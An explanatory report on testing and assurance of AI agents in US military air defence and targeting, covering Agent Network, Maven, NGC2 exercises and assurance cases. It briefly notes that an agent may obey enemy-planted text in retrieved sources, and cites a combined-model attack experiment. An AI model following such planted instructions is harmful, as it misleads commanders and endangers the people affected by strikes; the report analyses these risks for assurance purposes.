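# Testing and Assurance of AI Agents in Military Command and Coordination

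## What the systems do and how militaries test them

Command and control is the direction of forces by a commander, together with the staff, procedures and equipment that make it possible. In air warfare, much of the work is keeping an accurate picture of what is flying and choosing what to shoot down and what to attack on the ground. Software has helped with this for decades. Armed forces are now starting to use AI agents for parts of it. These are AI models with tools and memory that work towards a goal over many steps without an instruction for each one. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War) launched a network of such agents in June 2026 and promised to test it rigorously. Most public documents on how to test such systems are American, with some from Britain and NATO. Some test results are classified.

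Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which adjusts them as the situation changes. Their definition leaves open who or what performs each function, which is useful because software can take over part of control without anyone rewriting the doctrine. They argue that introducing an agent changes who decides what, who exchanges information with whom and who knows what, often without the organisation explicitly deciding to change any of it.

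### From a radar return to an interceptor

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) describes the American version of the air defence chain. The Joint Chiefs reissued the manual in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

The chain starts with detection, when a radar or another sensor picks up a return. A human operator or an automated process then decides whether to create a track, which is the record of one object in the air picture, with its position, course and assigned identity. Everyone further along the chain works from tracks, so an error in one track reaches all the units that share the picture.

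Operators next identify each track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and much of the risk of friendly fire (an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake) arises at this step. Positive identification relies on physical evidence, such as a coded reply from the aircraft's transponder, a pilot's sighting or an authenticated position report by radio. Procedural identification relies on behaviour, so an aircraft counts as friendly if it keeps to the agreed route, height and time. An aircraft that strays may count as hostile if nobody has positively identified it. Operators may also extend the identity of one aircraft to others flying in formation with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and warn that it raises the risk of both shooting at friendly aircraft and failing to engage enemy ones.

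Identification has long been partly automatic. The US Army's Patriot missile system and warships with the Aegis combat system can assign identities with no human in the loop. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this saves time when the sky is crowded, but they list the risks of mistaken identity, friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection of the enemy. Their doctrine also lets a commander facing a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles accept less certain identification, and more risk to friendly aircraft, so that fewer missiles get through.

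US doctrine separates three authorities: to assign a track an identity, to commit a weapon (for instance by sending a fighter towards the track) and to engage. One headquarters may hold all three, but engaging a track identified as hostile still requires a separate decision. Commanders delegate this decision further down when there is less time to act. The short-range units that fire on cruise missiles and drones may make it themselves, as may missile batteries for ballistic missiles. For enemy aircraft, a sector commander or someone higher normally decides.

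Then someone has to match weapons to tracks. There are usually more places to protect than weapons to protect them, so planners rank the places and accept risk for those at the bottom of the list. They also divide the sky into engagement zones, giving some to surface-to-air missiles, some to fighters and some to both at once. A shared zone demands great confidence in the air picture, since missiles and friendly fighters operate in the same space. How much freedom a battery has depends on the mode of control:

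- Under centralised control it must ask permission for each track.
- Under decentralised control the higher headquarters watches and steps in only by exception.
- A battery that has lost all communications acts alone, under the last orders and rules it received.

Assessment follows the engagement. When time allows, crews fire, check whether the target survived, and fire again only if it did. This practice, called shoot-look-shoot, saves interceptors.

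### From a target to an attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for the strike chain, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), sets out a cycle of six phases. The commander issues objectives and guidance. Staff then develop and rank possible targets, and compare the available weapons and other means for use against them. The commander decides and assigns forces, the units plan and carry out their missions, and analysts assess the damage. The phases can overlap.

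Deliberate targeting is used when there is time to plan, against targets that planners already know about. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives 72 hours as the long-standing timeline for planning a day's air sorties. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. A mobile missile launcher that leaves its shelter is a typical case. NATO (2016) describes a dynamic targeting process in which staff find the target, fix its position, track it, choose how to attack it, engage it, exploit the result and assess it. In a reservation to that doctrine, Italy holds that positive identification of the target belongs in the "fix" step.

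Legal and collateral damage checks apply whichever route a target takes. The commander's military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders stating when forces may fire. Some targets require special caution because attacking them could harm civilians or have political repercussions. Staff also keep a no-strike list. Attacking something on the list may violate international law or only policy, depending on why it was listed, so a machine that treats the list only as a set of forbidden coordinates loses this distinction.

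The attack also needs a clear path through the airspace. An airspace control order assigns routes, zones and times to everyone who flies, so that aircraft, artillery and air defences keep out of each other's way. Staff often amend and reissue it during intense operations. A launcher that is visible for only a few minutes leaves little time for all of these steps, which is a large part of why AI agents appeal to militaries.

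### Where the chains meet

The two chains may have different commanders. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) puts the air component commander in charge of attacks on enemy airfields and launchers, and an area air defence commander in charge of air defence. It also makes the air component commander responsible for integrating the two. In some operations one officer holds both posts, but the chains overlap physically in either case.

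The same radars and control posts may serve both air defence and air traffic. Tracking an incoming missile early helps staff work out where it came from, which gives the strike chain its next target. Strikes can also support air defence. When the air defence commander cannot protect a place adequately, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise recommending an attack on the aircraft or missiles that threaten it.

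The chains also share munitions. Some surface-to-air missiles can hit both aircraft and ballistic missiles, so a battery that fires one at an aircraft has one fewer to use against ballistic missiles. Commanders can save these missiles by putting fighters on patrol instead, but a fighter patrolling over a port is unavailable for offensive missions such as escorting a strike.

The overlap is most dangerous in airspace. Strike aircraft leave and return through zones where their own side's missiles are ready to fire. Planners give them minimum-risk routes, which are corridors that the air defence units know about. They also write procedures for recovering aircraft that cannot identify themselves. Fighters may also inspect a returning formation to make sure that no enemy aircraft has followed it. These measures all depend on the air defence side having up-to-date information about what the strike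 side is doing.

### What an agent adds

The automatic identification function in an older air defence system runs a fixed procedure on a fixed list of inputs, so its designers can specify the inputs and possible output labels in advance. A basic chatbot accepts a much wider range of inputs but only returns text. An agent has the same flexibility and can also take actions.

An operator gives the agent an objective, such as keeping the air picture current, but does not specify how to achieve it. The agent works out the steps and may reorder its priorities as circumstances change. It carries out the steps with tools that let it query a radar network, search an intelligence database or call on another command system. Because it chooses which sources to consult, it also shapes what the commander sees. Richard and colleagues treat this as a transfer of decision rights, even when the agent has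 no authority over weapons.

Memory carries information between sessions and between watches of operators, so an incoming crew starts with a picture that took hours to build. It also means the system may differ from the one testers examined a week earlier, even though nobody has announced a change.

The last addition is delegation, in which one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents. The orchestrator also sequences the work and combines the replies, which often arrive as ordinary prose, whereas older military systems exchange messages in fixed formats. The layout also includes the underlying AI model, which interprets and reasons, and an interface through which operators give instructions, receive recommendations and override them. Richard and colleagues present this layout as generic and do not claim that any fielded system uses it.

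A single run of such a system can involve dozens of steps. The sequence of reasoning, tool calls and messages is called the run's trajectory. Because each step builds on the previous one, small variations can accumulate, and two runs from the same starting point may end with different recommendations. A tester who looks only at the final answer misses most of what the agent did.

### Agent Network and the Maven Smart System

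Maven Smart System is the older of the two American programmes. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a software platform that the government owns and Palantir developed. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images, maps and other feeds for commanders and analysts, and it speeds up targeting. Officials credit it with a large role in the 2026 air campaign against Iran. CSET classes Maven as an AI decision support system, which it defines as software that uses AI tools to take in, generate, share and act upon information. "Act upon" can cover many kinds of action, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

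The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, the deputy defence secretary ordered its transition to a programme of record, meaning a formal acquisition programme. The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands. A fault in Maven would now reach many more headquarters than two years ago.

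Agent Network builds on this work. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Pentagon's own account of the project, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The project involves the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, and its contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, which makes AI orchestration software. It is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the Pentagon's AI strategy, with timelines the Pentagon calls aggressive.

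The Pentagon states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that fires or decides by itself what a force will fire at, but still allows one that searches thousands of reports and gives an officer a handful of options. Whether that counts as selecting depends partly on how the word is defined, but a test has to cover the filtering as well as the final choice. The Pentagon also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The announcement gives no pass criteria and does not name who will do the testing.

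In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme says many defence offices are also starting to deploy agents, and that staff are keen to build their own. The official expects governing them all to be nearly impossible.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads Agent Network and supports Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, with existing programmes continuing as before, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts are urging the Pentagon to share more about the office with the public, as it did under the old name.

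### Testing, evaluating and deciding to field

Richard and colleagues distinguish between testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system, which people often conflate. Testing means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, such as how many tracks an identification agent labels correctly in a given scenario. Evaluation means judging those data against criteria set for the purpose. The authority that decides whether to field the system weighs the evaluation against military need, cost and schedule, and is usually outside the test organisation.

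A commander facing missile attacks may accept an agent that fell short of a test criterion because the alternative is an exhausted crew with no agent. Another commander may refuse an agent that met every criterion because the criteria left out conditions that matter in that theatre. Neither decision changes the test results. Since commanders can accept agents that fell short, the fact that a force has fielded a system is weak evidence that it passed any test.

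Testers work at several stages. In component testing, they examine one part alone, for example by giving the identification agent recorded tracks whose true identities they know. In integration testing, they connect the parts and check how they behave together, such as whether the allocation software reads the identities correctly and what happens when a data link drops. In operational testing, typical users work with the system under realistic conditions, before or during fielding. For air defence, that would mean an ordinary crew at the end of a long watch, dealing with enemy jamming and a confused air picture. Monitoring continues once the system is in service.

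Each stage tests something different, and a good result at one stage does not guarantee a good result at the next. For example, an identification agent can score well on recorded tracks and still send its results in a form that another agent misreads. Some testers therefore ask for an assurance case, which sets out a claim about the system, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two.

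### An invented example

The following case is invented and describes no real system. It is structured much like a planning scenario from Richard and colleagues, in which an orchestrator divides campaign planning among sub-agents for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection.

A command post on a coast defends a port and an air base against cruise and ballistic missiles, which the enemy is firing from mobile launchers inland. The commander has given an orchestrator the goal of protecting both sites and reducing further launches. The orchestrator directs three sub-agents. One identifies tracks, another allocates the batteries' limited stock of interceptors, some of which work against both kinds of missile, and the third plans strikes on the launchers. The sub-agents exchange short written summaries through the orchestrator, use the same radars and share a memory that lasts from one watch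 to the next. None of them can fire. An air defence officer approves each engagement, and a strike officer, advised by a lawyer, approves each attack.

Four friendly aircraft have just attacked a launcher and are returning along a minimum-risk route that crosses the batteries' engagement zone. The transponder on one of them has stopped working because of damage. A group of enemy cruise missiles is approaching from roughly the same direction.

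For the aircraft to land safely, the strike planner's route and return time have to reach the identification agent. That agent has to keep all four tracks classified as friendly, including the silent one. The allocation agent has to keep interceptors away from the aircraft while still covering the port. The air defence officer has perhaps a minute to review the orchestrator's recommendation.

People disagree about how much evidence a force should have before it relies on AI agents. One view is that forces should field agents quickly and test them in use, because delay also does harm in war and forces learn things in real operations that they can't learn on a test range. Another is that the evidence should come first, because a failure in combat can kill people before anyone has learned from it. A third is that some decisions should stay with people however well the agents perform in tests.

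## The case for fielding quickly and testing in use

People who want to field AI agents early usually begin by arguing that the process they hope to replace is too slow. Armies used to develop a system, test it and then field it, and by the time soldiers received it, the threat or the technology had changed. AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies* reports that Colonel Don Sedivy of the US Army's Cyber Center of Excellence described the old process this way in August 2026. Delay also leaves soldiers fighting with the equipment that the late system should have replaced.

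Another argument is that nobody knows what a command system needs until people work with it. Cameron Stanley, who testified to Congress in May 2026 as the Pentagon's AI chief, gives an example from Maven's early years in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and Maven's first models could pick out the objects that mattered. The models helped less than the team had hoped because the analysts still worked with slides and eight disconnected screens. A laboratory test would have given the model a good score and missed this problem. The team then placed engineers beside the people doing the work and built the tools around them.

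Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine Corps programme called Project Dynamis, worries that the services will build separate systems and then "try in combat to figure out how they connect", as he told Breaking Defense in *Marines aim to be CJACD2 ‘fast follower’ with Dynamis Series* (2026). If he is right, the cautious choice is to give troops unfinished software in peacetime.

### The January 2026 strategy

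The Department of War (2026) turned this reasoning into orders with an AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed on 9 January. Hegseth calls military AI a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He does not estimate either risk, but argues that commercial models improve very quickly, that adversaries can use them too, and that the side that learns faster will win. He sees failure as part of that learning. In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, a speech from the same month, he complained that his department had never accepted failure, "and so we never fail, which means we never learn".

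Seven pace-setting projects are meant to show the new speed. Three concern warfighting. Swarm Forge tries out new ways of fighting with and against AI, Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Agent Network covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) Two others serve intelligence, and two serve the Pentagon's everyday work. Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to arrange a first demonstration with a user. Hegseth also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

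The strategy lists test and evaluation as one of several "blockers", along with contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. Much of the testing moves into the field, where operators try the software, comment within days and receive an update. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by adoption instead of reliability. This is a little unfair, since mission impact could include reliability, but Hegseth asks for no figures on how often a system errs.

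A later White House memorandum sets stricter written requirements. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it requires AI to be reliable enough for its task and robust in conditions its makers did not expect, and it makes assurance a contract requirement. The pace has not slowed, however, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a plan to bring a new command for drones and robots to initial capability by October 2027, a year after Hegseth proposed it.

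### Operation Epic Fury

The main evidence that fast fielding works comes from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 air campaign against Iran. Stanley testified that Maven and a companion system, the War Data Platform, had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks and had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across US Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably cover different parts of the work, but he defines neither, so it is unclear which steps now take seconds.

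The figures do show that the software held up under a heavy load, as the number of users grew fourfold and daily AI data consumption grew eightfold. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the military had also combined Maven with Claude, a commercial AI model from Anthropic, and that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations.

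All of Stanley's numbers measure speed or volume. He does not report how many targets were wrong, how many recommendations officers rejected or how many civilians died. A strike on a misidentified building would count towards the 13,000 just as a strike on a missile launcher would. A count of strikes cannot establish what Stanley told Congress, that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to scale it up. The evidence for Agent Network is weaker still, because Stanley names it among the projects under way but credits the results in Iran to Maven and the War Data Platform.

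### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army has a fuller public record of testing in use. Its Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one shared pool of data. It has four layers: radios and satellite links that carry the data, servers and cloud computing that store it, a data layer that makes it available, and applications, some with AI, that use it. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tested the system in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, while the 25th Infantry Division tested a rival version.

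At the first Ivy Sting, in September 2025, soldiers used a new software tool to fire live howitzers earlier than they had planned, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Anduril, the lead contractor, counted 26 missions and wrote that crews using its system fired within seconds while crews with the old equipment struggled with delays. Less than two weeks earlier, an internal Army memo had called the prototype "very high risk". Any authorised user could open any application or data regardless of clearance, and the system did not log what users did, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). One application had 25 serious flaws in its code.

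Anduril replied that the memo was out of date, and Palantir said that nobody had found a flaw in its platform. The Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of a process for finding and fixing such problems. By August 2026, every application went through code scans and risk assessments before it entered the system, officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). This is how testing in use should work. The missing log is still a serious problem for testers, because without one it is hard to tell afterwards whether a mistake came from the software or its user.

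The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives at the third Ivy Sting, in December. The Washington Times (2025) reported that clearing a strike now took seconds instead of up to 20 minutes. Clearing means checking that the airspace is free, no friendly troops are in the way and the weapon is ready. However, the artillery software could not calculate all the missions. It was not due until January, and the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the attempt "massively aspirational". AFCEA also described day-long "Solution Summits" at which the division put such problems to companies.

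After an exercise in January and February 2026, the Army Test and Evaluation Command judged the radio and satellite links resilient but "not stressed to the fullest capacity", according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* describes a harder test in May, an exercise called Ivy Mass, in which an opposing force used a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams against the division. Partial jamming worked better than total jamming, because soldiers whose links merely became unreliable assumed their equipment was faulty and tried to fix it instead of looking for a jammer. Developers are now working on algorithms to distinguish jamming from equipment faults, and commanders expect to change their tactics.

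In June the Army chose a single data layer for both divisions after ten months of trials, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The largest test took place in July and ran for ten days in the Mojave Desert against a live opposing force. AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026) reports that nearly 9,000 soldiers took part and carried out more than 2,000 fire missions, with times to target ranging from seconds to minutes.

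DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) draws on four days with the troops and gives a more mixed account. Soldiers liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, but reported that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications did not show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. On the day the exercise ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale, which left little time to analyse the results. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Ellis calls the system "functional but not optimized".

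The rollout was more gradual than the announcement suggests. Lawrence (2026) reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps received only the communications and computing layers in September, with the data and applications to come later. Another headquarters, I Corps, was to begin receiving the full system in October. The data and application layers contain the AI, and the Army finds them the hardest to evaluate. Christopher Nelson, an officer at the test command, told the August conference that his organisation had never evaluated a data layer, because the Army had never had one. "Evaluating AI is tough," he said. In his view, asking a language model how it reached an answer does not help, because the reply only confirms the biases of the user and the model. He asked the companies in the audience for ideas.

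Nelson nonetheless defends the pace. His evaluators have joined more than ten exercises, where they report problems as they find them, and they still answer to the Army's vice chief of staff, not the programme. He argues that frequent early tests make speed "an enabler of rigor". His argument is plausible for faults that show up often, such as an overheating antenna. But frequent testing also requires enough evaluators, and the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational test office in 2025.

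### Project Dynamis

The Marine Corps founded Project Dynamis in September 2025 to speed up its part in connecting the services' sensors and weapons (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps Announces Project Dynamis to Accelerate AI-Powered Decision Advantage*, 2025). The project runs short events called serials and attaches some to exercises other services have already planned, which saves money and forces the systems to work together. The first serial, in December, demonstrated shared data transport, and the second set an engineering baseline.

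The fifth ran at five sites in March 2026, and part of it joined an Ivy Sting. An Army special forces group passed target data from a commercial network through the 4th Infantry Division's systems to a Marine rocket launcher. The data crossed three networks with less manual input than usual, though people still oversaw it and could intervene. The long-range fires were simulated. By sharing the rockets' flight paths digitally, the Marines cut the time needed for airspace deconfliction (keeping aircraft and munitions out of each other's way) by up to 80 per cent, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026).

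That account mentions no failures, but engineers rewrote displays and data formats during the event, so something evidently needed correcting. It also describes the new workflow as more accurate but gives no figure. The 80 per cent figure does not show whether the faster process missed a conflict that the slower one would have caught, which is what matters for returning strike aircraft. Rewriting software during a trial also makes the results harder to interpret, because the version in use at the end differs from the one in use at the start.

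### Rare errors and unrecorded ones

The exercises support much of the case. The antennas would not have overheated in an air-conditioned laboratory, and soldiers mistook jamming for a fault only when a real unit was tested under pressure. But the red team at Ivy Mass could explain the soldiers' mistake because it had done the jamming. In a war, only the enemy would have known the cause, and the unit would have reported faulty equipment. The evidence for testing early with real crews is therefore much stronger than the evidence for testing in combat.

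Other errors can also go unnoticed in combat. If an agent leaves a real launcher off an officer's list of options, nobody will notice unless someone looks for it separately. A mistaken strike may be counted as a success until an investigator visits the site. Sometimes the software that identified the target also checks the strike. In a trial described by a vendor in COTS Journal, AI models identified tanks in drone video and, after the artillery fired, compared images to verify the hit. If the models had mistaken a truck for a tank, the comparison could have confirmed a hit on the truck without revealing the mistake.

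Disasters are also rare, so testers have few chances to observe them. In the invented coastal example, the agents face a damaged transponder, a missile attack from the same direction and an officer with a minute to decide. A force might use its agents for months without meeting that combination. If an error has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each mission, there is about an 82 per cent chance that it will not appear in 2,000 missions, the number in the Mojave exercise. Commanders may take the absence of errors as a reason to rely on the system more.

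Supporters of fast fielding reply that a person makes the final decision. Hegseth told the Senate that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes a fire support officer sending each NGC2 mission to the guns. This step protects people if the officer has the time and information to notice a mistake. Strike clearance used to take 20 minutes. Some of that time was waiting, which can be removed without harm, but some may have been checking, and the Army has not published how much of each the software removed.

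They also point out that the older methods fail. Tired analysts miss things, and Ellis found one unit's supply status written on a piece of ration-pack cardboard behind a radio. An agent that makes mistakes may still do better than that, and it would be wrong to hold it to a standard that no human staff has met. But human mistakes tend to vary between analysts, while a flaw in shared software can recur in every headquarters that uses it. A fair comparison needs error rates for both methods on the same tasks, and Stanley's testimony and the Army's published accounts of NGC2 give none for either method. The Air Force's DASH experiments come closer, because they compared crews with and without AI tools.

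## The case for evidence before fielding

A weak system that everyone trusts can leave a force worse off than no system. Officers without an AI agent know they must build the air picture themselves and staff the command post accordingly. Officers who trust an agent may put fewer people on watch, or let strike aircraft return closer to an expected attack. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert call misplaced confidence of this kind "more dangerous than no capability at all", because commanders build their tactics on it.

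The worst surprises are likely to come where systems connect. A drone, a radar and a missile battery can each pass their own tests and then fail together. Joint exercises could reveal such failures, but organisers often cut them to save time or money. In an experiment with Project Overmatch, a US Navy networking project, developers delivered a new capability quickly by remote update, but checking that it worked with other systems at scale proved slow and complicated.

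The F-35 fighter is an example of evidence that came late. Some combat scenarios are too dangerous or too expensive to fly, so the programme needed a simulator that testers could trust. The simulator's first builders underestimated the job, and the programme had to start it again. By the time it worked, the manufacturer had produced more than 1,000 aircraft, and the problems that testers then found cost more to fix than they would have earlier. The comparison only partly fits AI agents, because software is easier to change than an aircraft. But even if a developer replaces a faulty agent overnight, that does not undo the strikes that officers approved on its advice.

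Schmidt and colleagues also argue that skipping tests slows adoption because troops use an unproven tool cautiously or not at all, but they give no figures. Maven passed 100,000 users without any published error rates, which suggests that many staff are less wary than Schmidt and colleagues assume, although the number of users does not measure how much they rely on the software.

There is also a legal reason to test before fielding. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, presents testing as a way for the US military to use AI in line with the law of armed conflict. An officer who has to judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm needs to know roughly how often the software mistakes a house for a command post.

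### The assurance case

People who want evidence before fielding ask a force to write down why it trusts a system, usually in an assurance case, which states a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes an assurance case as a logical structure for organising evidence about both the product and how developers made it. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) takes the idea from software safety and applies it to military systems that make their own decisions.

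In the invented coastal example, the claim might be that the orchestrator never recommends firing at a friendly aircraft. The evidence might be that testers replayed 400 recorded raids with friendly aircraft in the engagement zone, and the orchestrator never recommended firing at one. The argument would be that these raids resemble what the command post will face, so the agents will behave in the field as they did in the tests.

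An argument for fielding agents can fail even when its evidence is flawless, because the tests may not match field conditions. Suppose every friendly aircraft in the recordings had a working transponder. The 400 clean runs then don't show how the agents would handle a damaged aircraft whose transponder has failed. The testers may also have cleared the agents' memory before each run, while the agents at the command post carry notes from three earlier watches. A reviewer who sees only "400 runs, no errors" cannot notice either problem. A written argument has to list the ways in which the tests resemble the field, so the reviewer can check each one. The force can then run more tests or narrow the claim to aircraft with working transponders.

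*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that an assurance claim name the versions of the system and the model, the tools, the operating conditions, who holds authority and how much risk is acceptable. Evidence from different sources needs care when the sources share a weakness. If a simulator and a set of replays both come from the same faulty radar recordings, their results will agree but be wrong.

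Researchers disagree about how strong the argument must be. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, requires it to be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no new information should overturn it. Hardly any argument about combat could fully meet that standard. Tate and colleagues require only enough assurance "for the purposes at hand".

### Eight assumptions about the system under test

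Richard and colleagues examined the arguments military testers already rely on. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. An activity counted as a practice if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. The practices cover eight qualities, such as robustness, security and human-machine teamwork, and three stages: single components, integrated systems and systems in service.

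The researchers then worked out what each method takes for granted about the system, and kept an assumption only if the description stated it or directly implied it. They also held about a dozen interviews with people in operational testing, defence acquisition, AI evaluation and military AI policy, which they used to inform and qualify the findings. They arrived at eight assumptions, and they argue that agents weaken all of them:

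- Testers can sort a system's behaviour into classes and try an example of each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two troop movements. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before it begins. A test plan could file both under "reassign a unit" and try only the harmless one.
- Testers know what inputs the system will receive. An agent chooses its sources as it runs, and it may treat text that it retrieves as an instruction, including text that an enemy has planted.
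- The set of connected systems stays the same. Agents can gain tools, databases and sub-agents after testing, and when an ally's system joins a coalition network, the tested list of connections is immediately out of date.
- Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process. An agent's runs diverge, so two staffs with the same problem and the same planning agent may receive different plans, although neither has made a mistake.
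- A test result holds until somebody declares a change. An agent's memory can change its behaviour without any declaration, and a new watch may inherit the agent's guesses mixed in with its observations.
- The goal stays fixed. An agent may reorder its priorities because the intelligence has changed or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the output can look the same in both cases.
- Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave. Sub-agents for supply, strikes and intelligence collection can each return a sound plan that puts the same units in different places. Staff officers used to find such conflicts by talking to each other, and the orchestrator replaces those conversations.
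- A human operator can step in. That takes time and an accurate idea of what the system is doing, but the agent sets the pace of recommendations, so officers have least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest.

Some of these assumptions were shaky before agents existed, as the need for integration tests shows, but a single agent can now strain all eight at once. The features responsible, such as memory and the freedom to choose sources, are also the reasons to buy the agent, so removing them would make it easier to test but much less useful.

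It is unknown how badly the assumptions fail in practice. Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own and inferred the problems from the properties of agents and the descriptions of the methods. They cite a non-military experiment in which researchers attacked two AI models that each produced unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. An attacker who combined the two succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attacker and no command system, but it shows that testing components separately can badly underestimate the risk of the combined system.

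The study also reviews only public documents. Classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps, and official frameworks rarely record the informal skill of experienced testers. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, so the interviews are a weak check on what the documents leave out. The study is good evidence that the published methods do not justify general trust in agents, but it is not evidence that any particular fielded agent is unsafe.

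### From broad claims to narrow ones

Richard and colleagues conclude that the argument is the weak part of the assurance case. Testers can still state claims and collect evidence, and their results may satisfy every procedural requirement, but the results no longer support conclusions about how the system will behave in the field. The public record therefore cannot support a broad claim such as "the orchestrator coordinates air defence safely".

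A force could still make narrower claims if the methods for testing them mature. It might claim that an agent is reliable in one role under stated conditions (its operating envelope), that testers can recognise a dangerous sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable, or that they have measured how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. It might also claim that software checks certain actions against fixed rules, called runtime constraints, before anyone carries them out.

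On the coast, a runtime constraint could block any recommendation to engage a track inside the minimum-risk route while the four aircraft are due to return. Testers can examine a short rule like this far more thoroughly than the agents' reasoning. However, the rule protects the aircraft only if they keep to the route and the return time is correct. It would also block a recommendation to engage a cruise missile flying along the route, so the air defence officer would have to spot that missile without the agents' help.

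*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers wording for claims of this kind. One example limits the safety claim to text inputs from internal sources and to authorised employees. Another adds a mechanism that halts the system, reduces its functions or hands control to a person when its behaviour leaves the range that testers have validated. The second is more useful in war, where conditions change without warning, but it depends on a working detector, which also needs testing.

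Richard and colleagues set out ten claims that testers could try to support: three about specifying the agent's behaviour, three about its stability and four about teams of agents. They wrote none about human supervision, because evidence about it depends on operator studies that were outside the documents they reviewed. Many of the methods they suggest exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. Where no method exists, they want a named owner for the remaining risk and a condition on which the approval expires. Some evidence can only come from monitoring the agent in service, so the authority that fields it has to keep renewing its decision.

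### Earlier warnings

The problem is older than AI agents. The US Air Force asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to study how it tested AI. Their report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that testing relied largely on improvised procedures. Most of the projects the committee reviewed followed sound commercial practice, but the Air Force had no standard process that the next project could reuse. Its work had focused on image recognition and language processing and had not fully extended to testing whole systems. The Pentagon had not yet issued formal guidance on AI testing for all the services, though its AI office published a framework for testing integrated AI systems in 2024.

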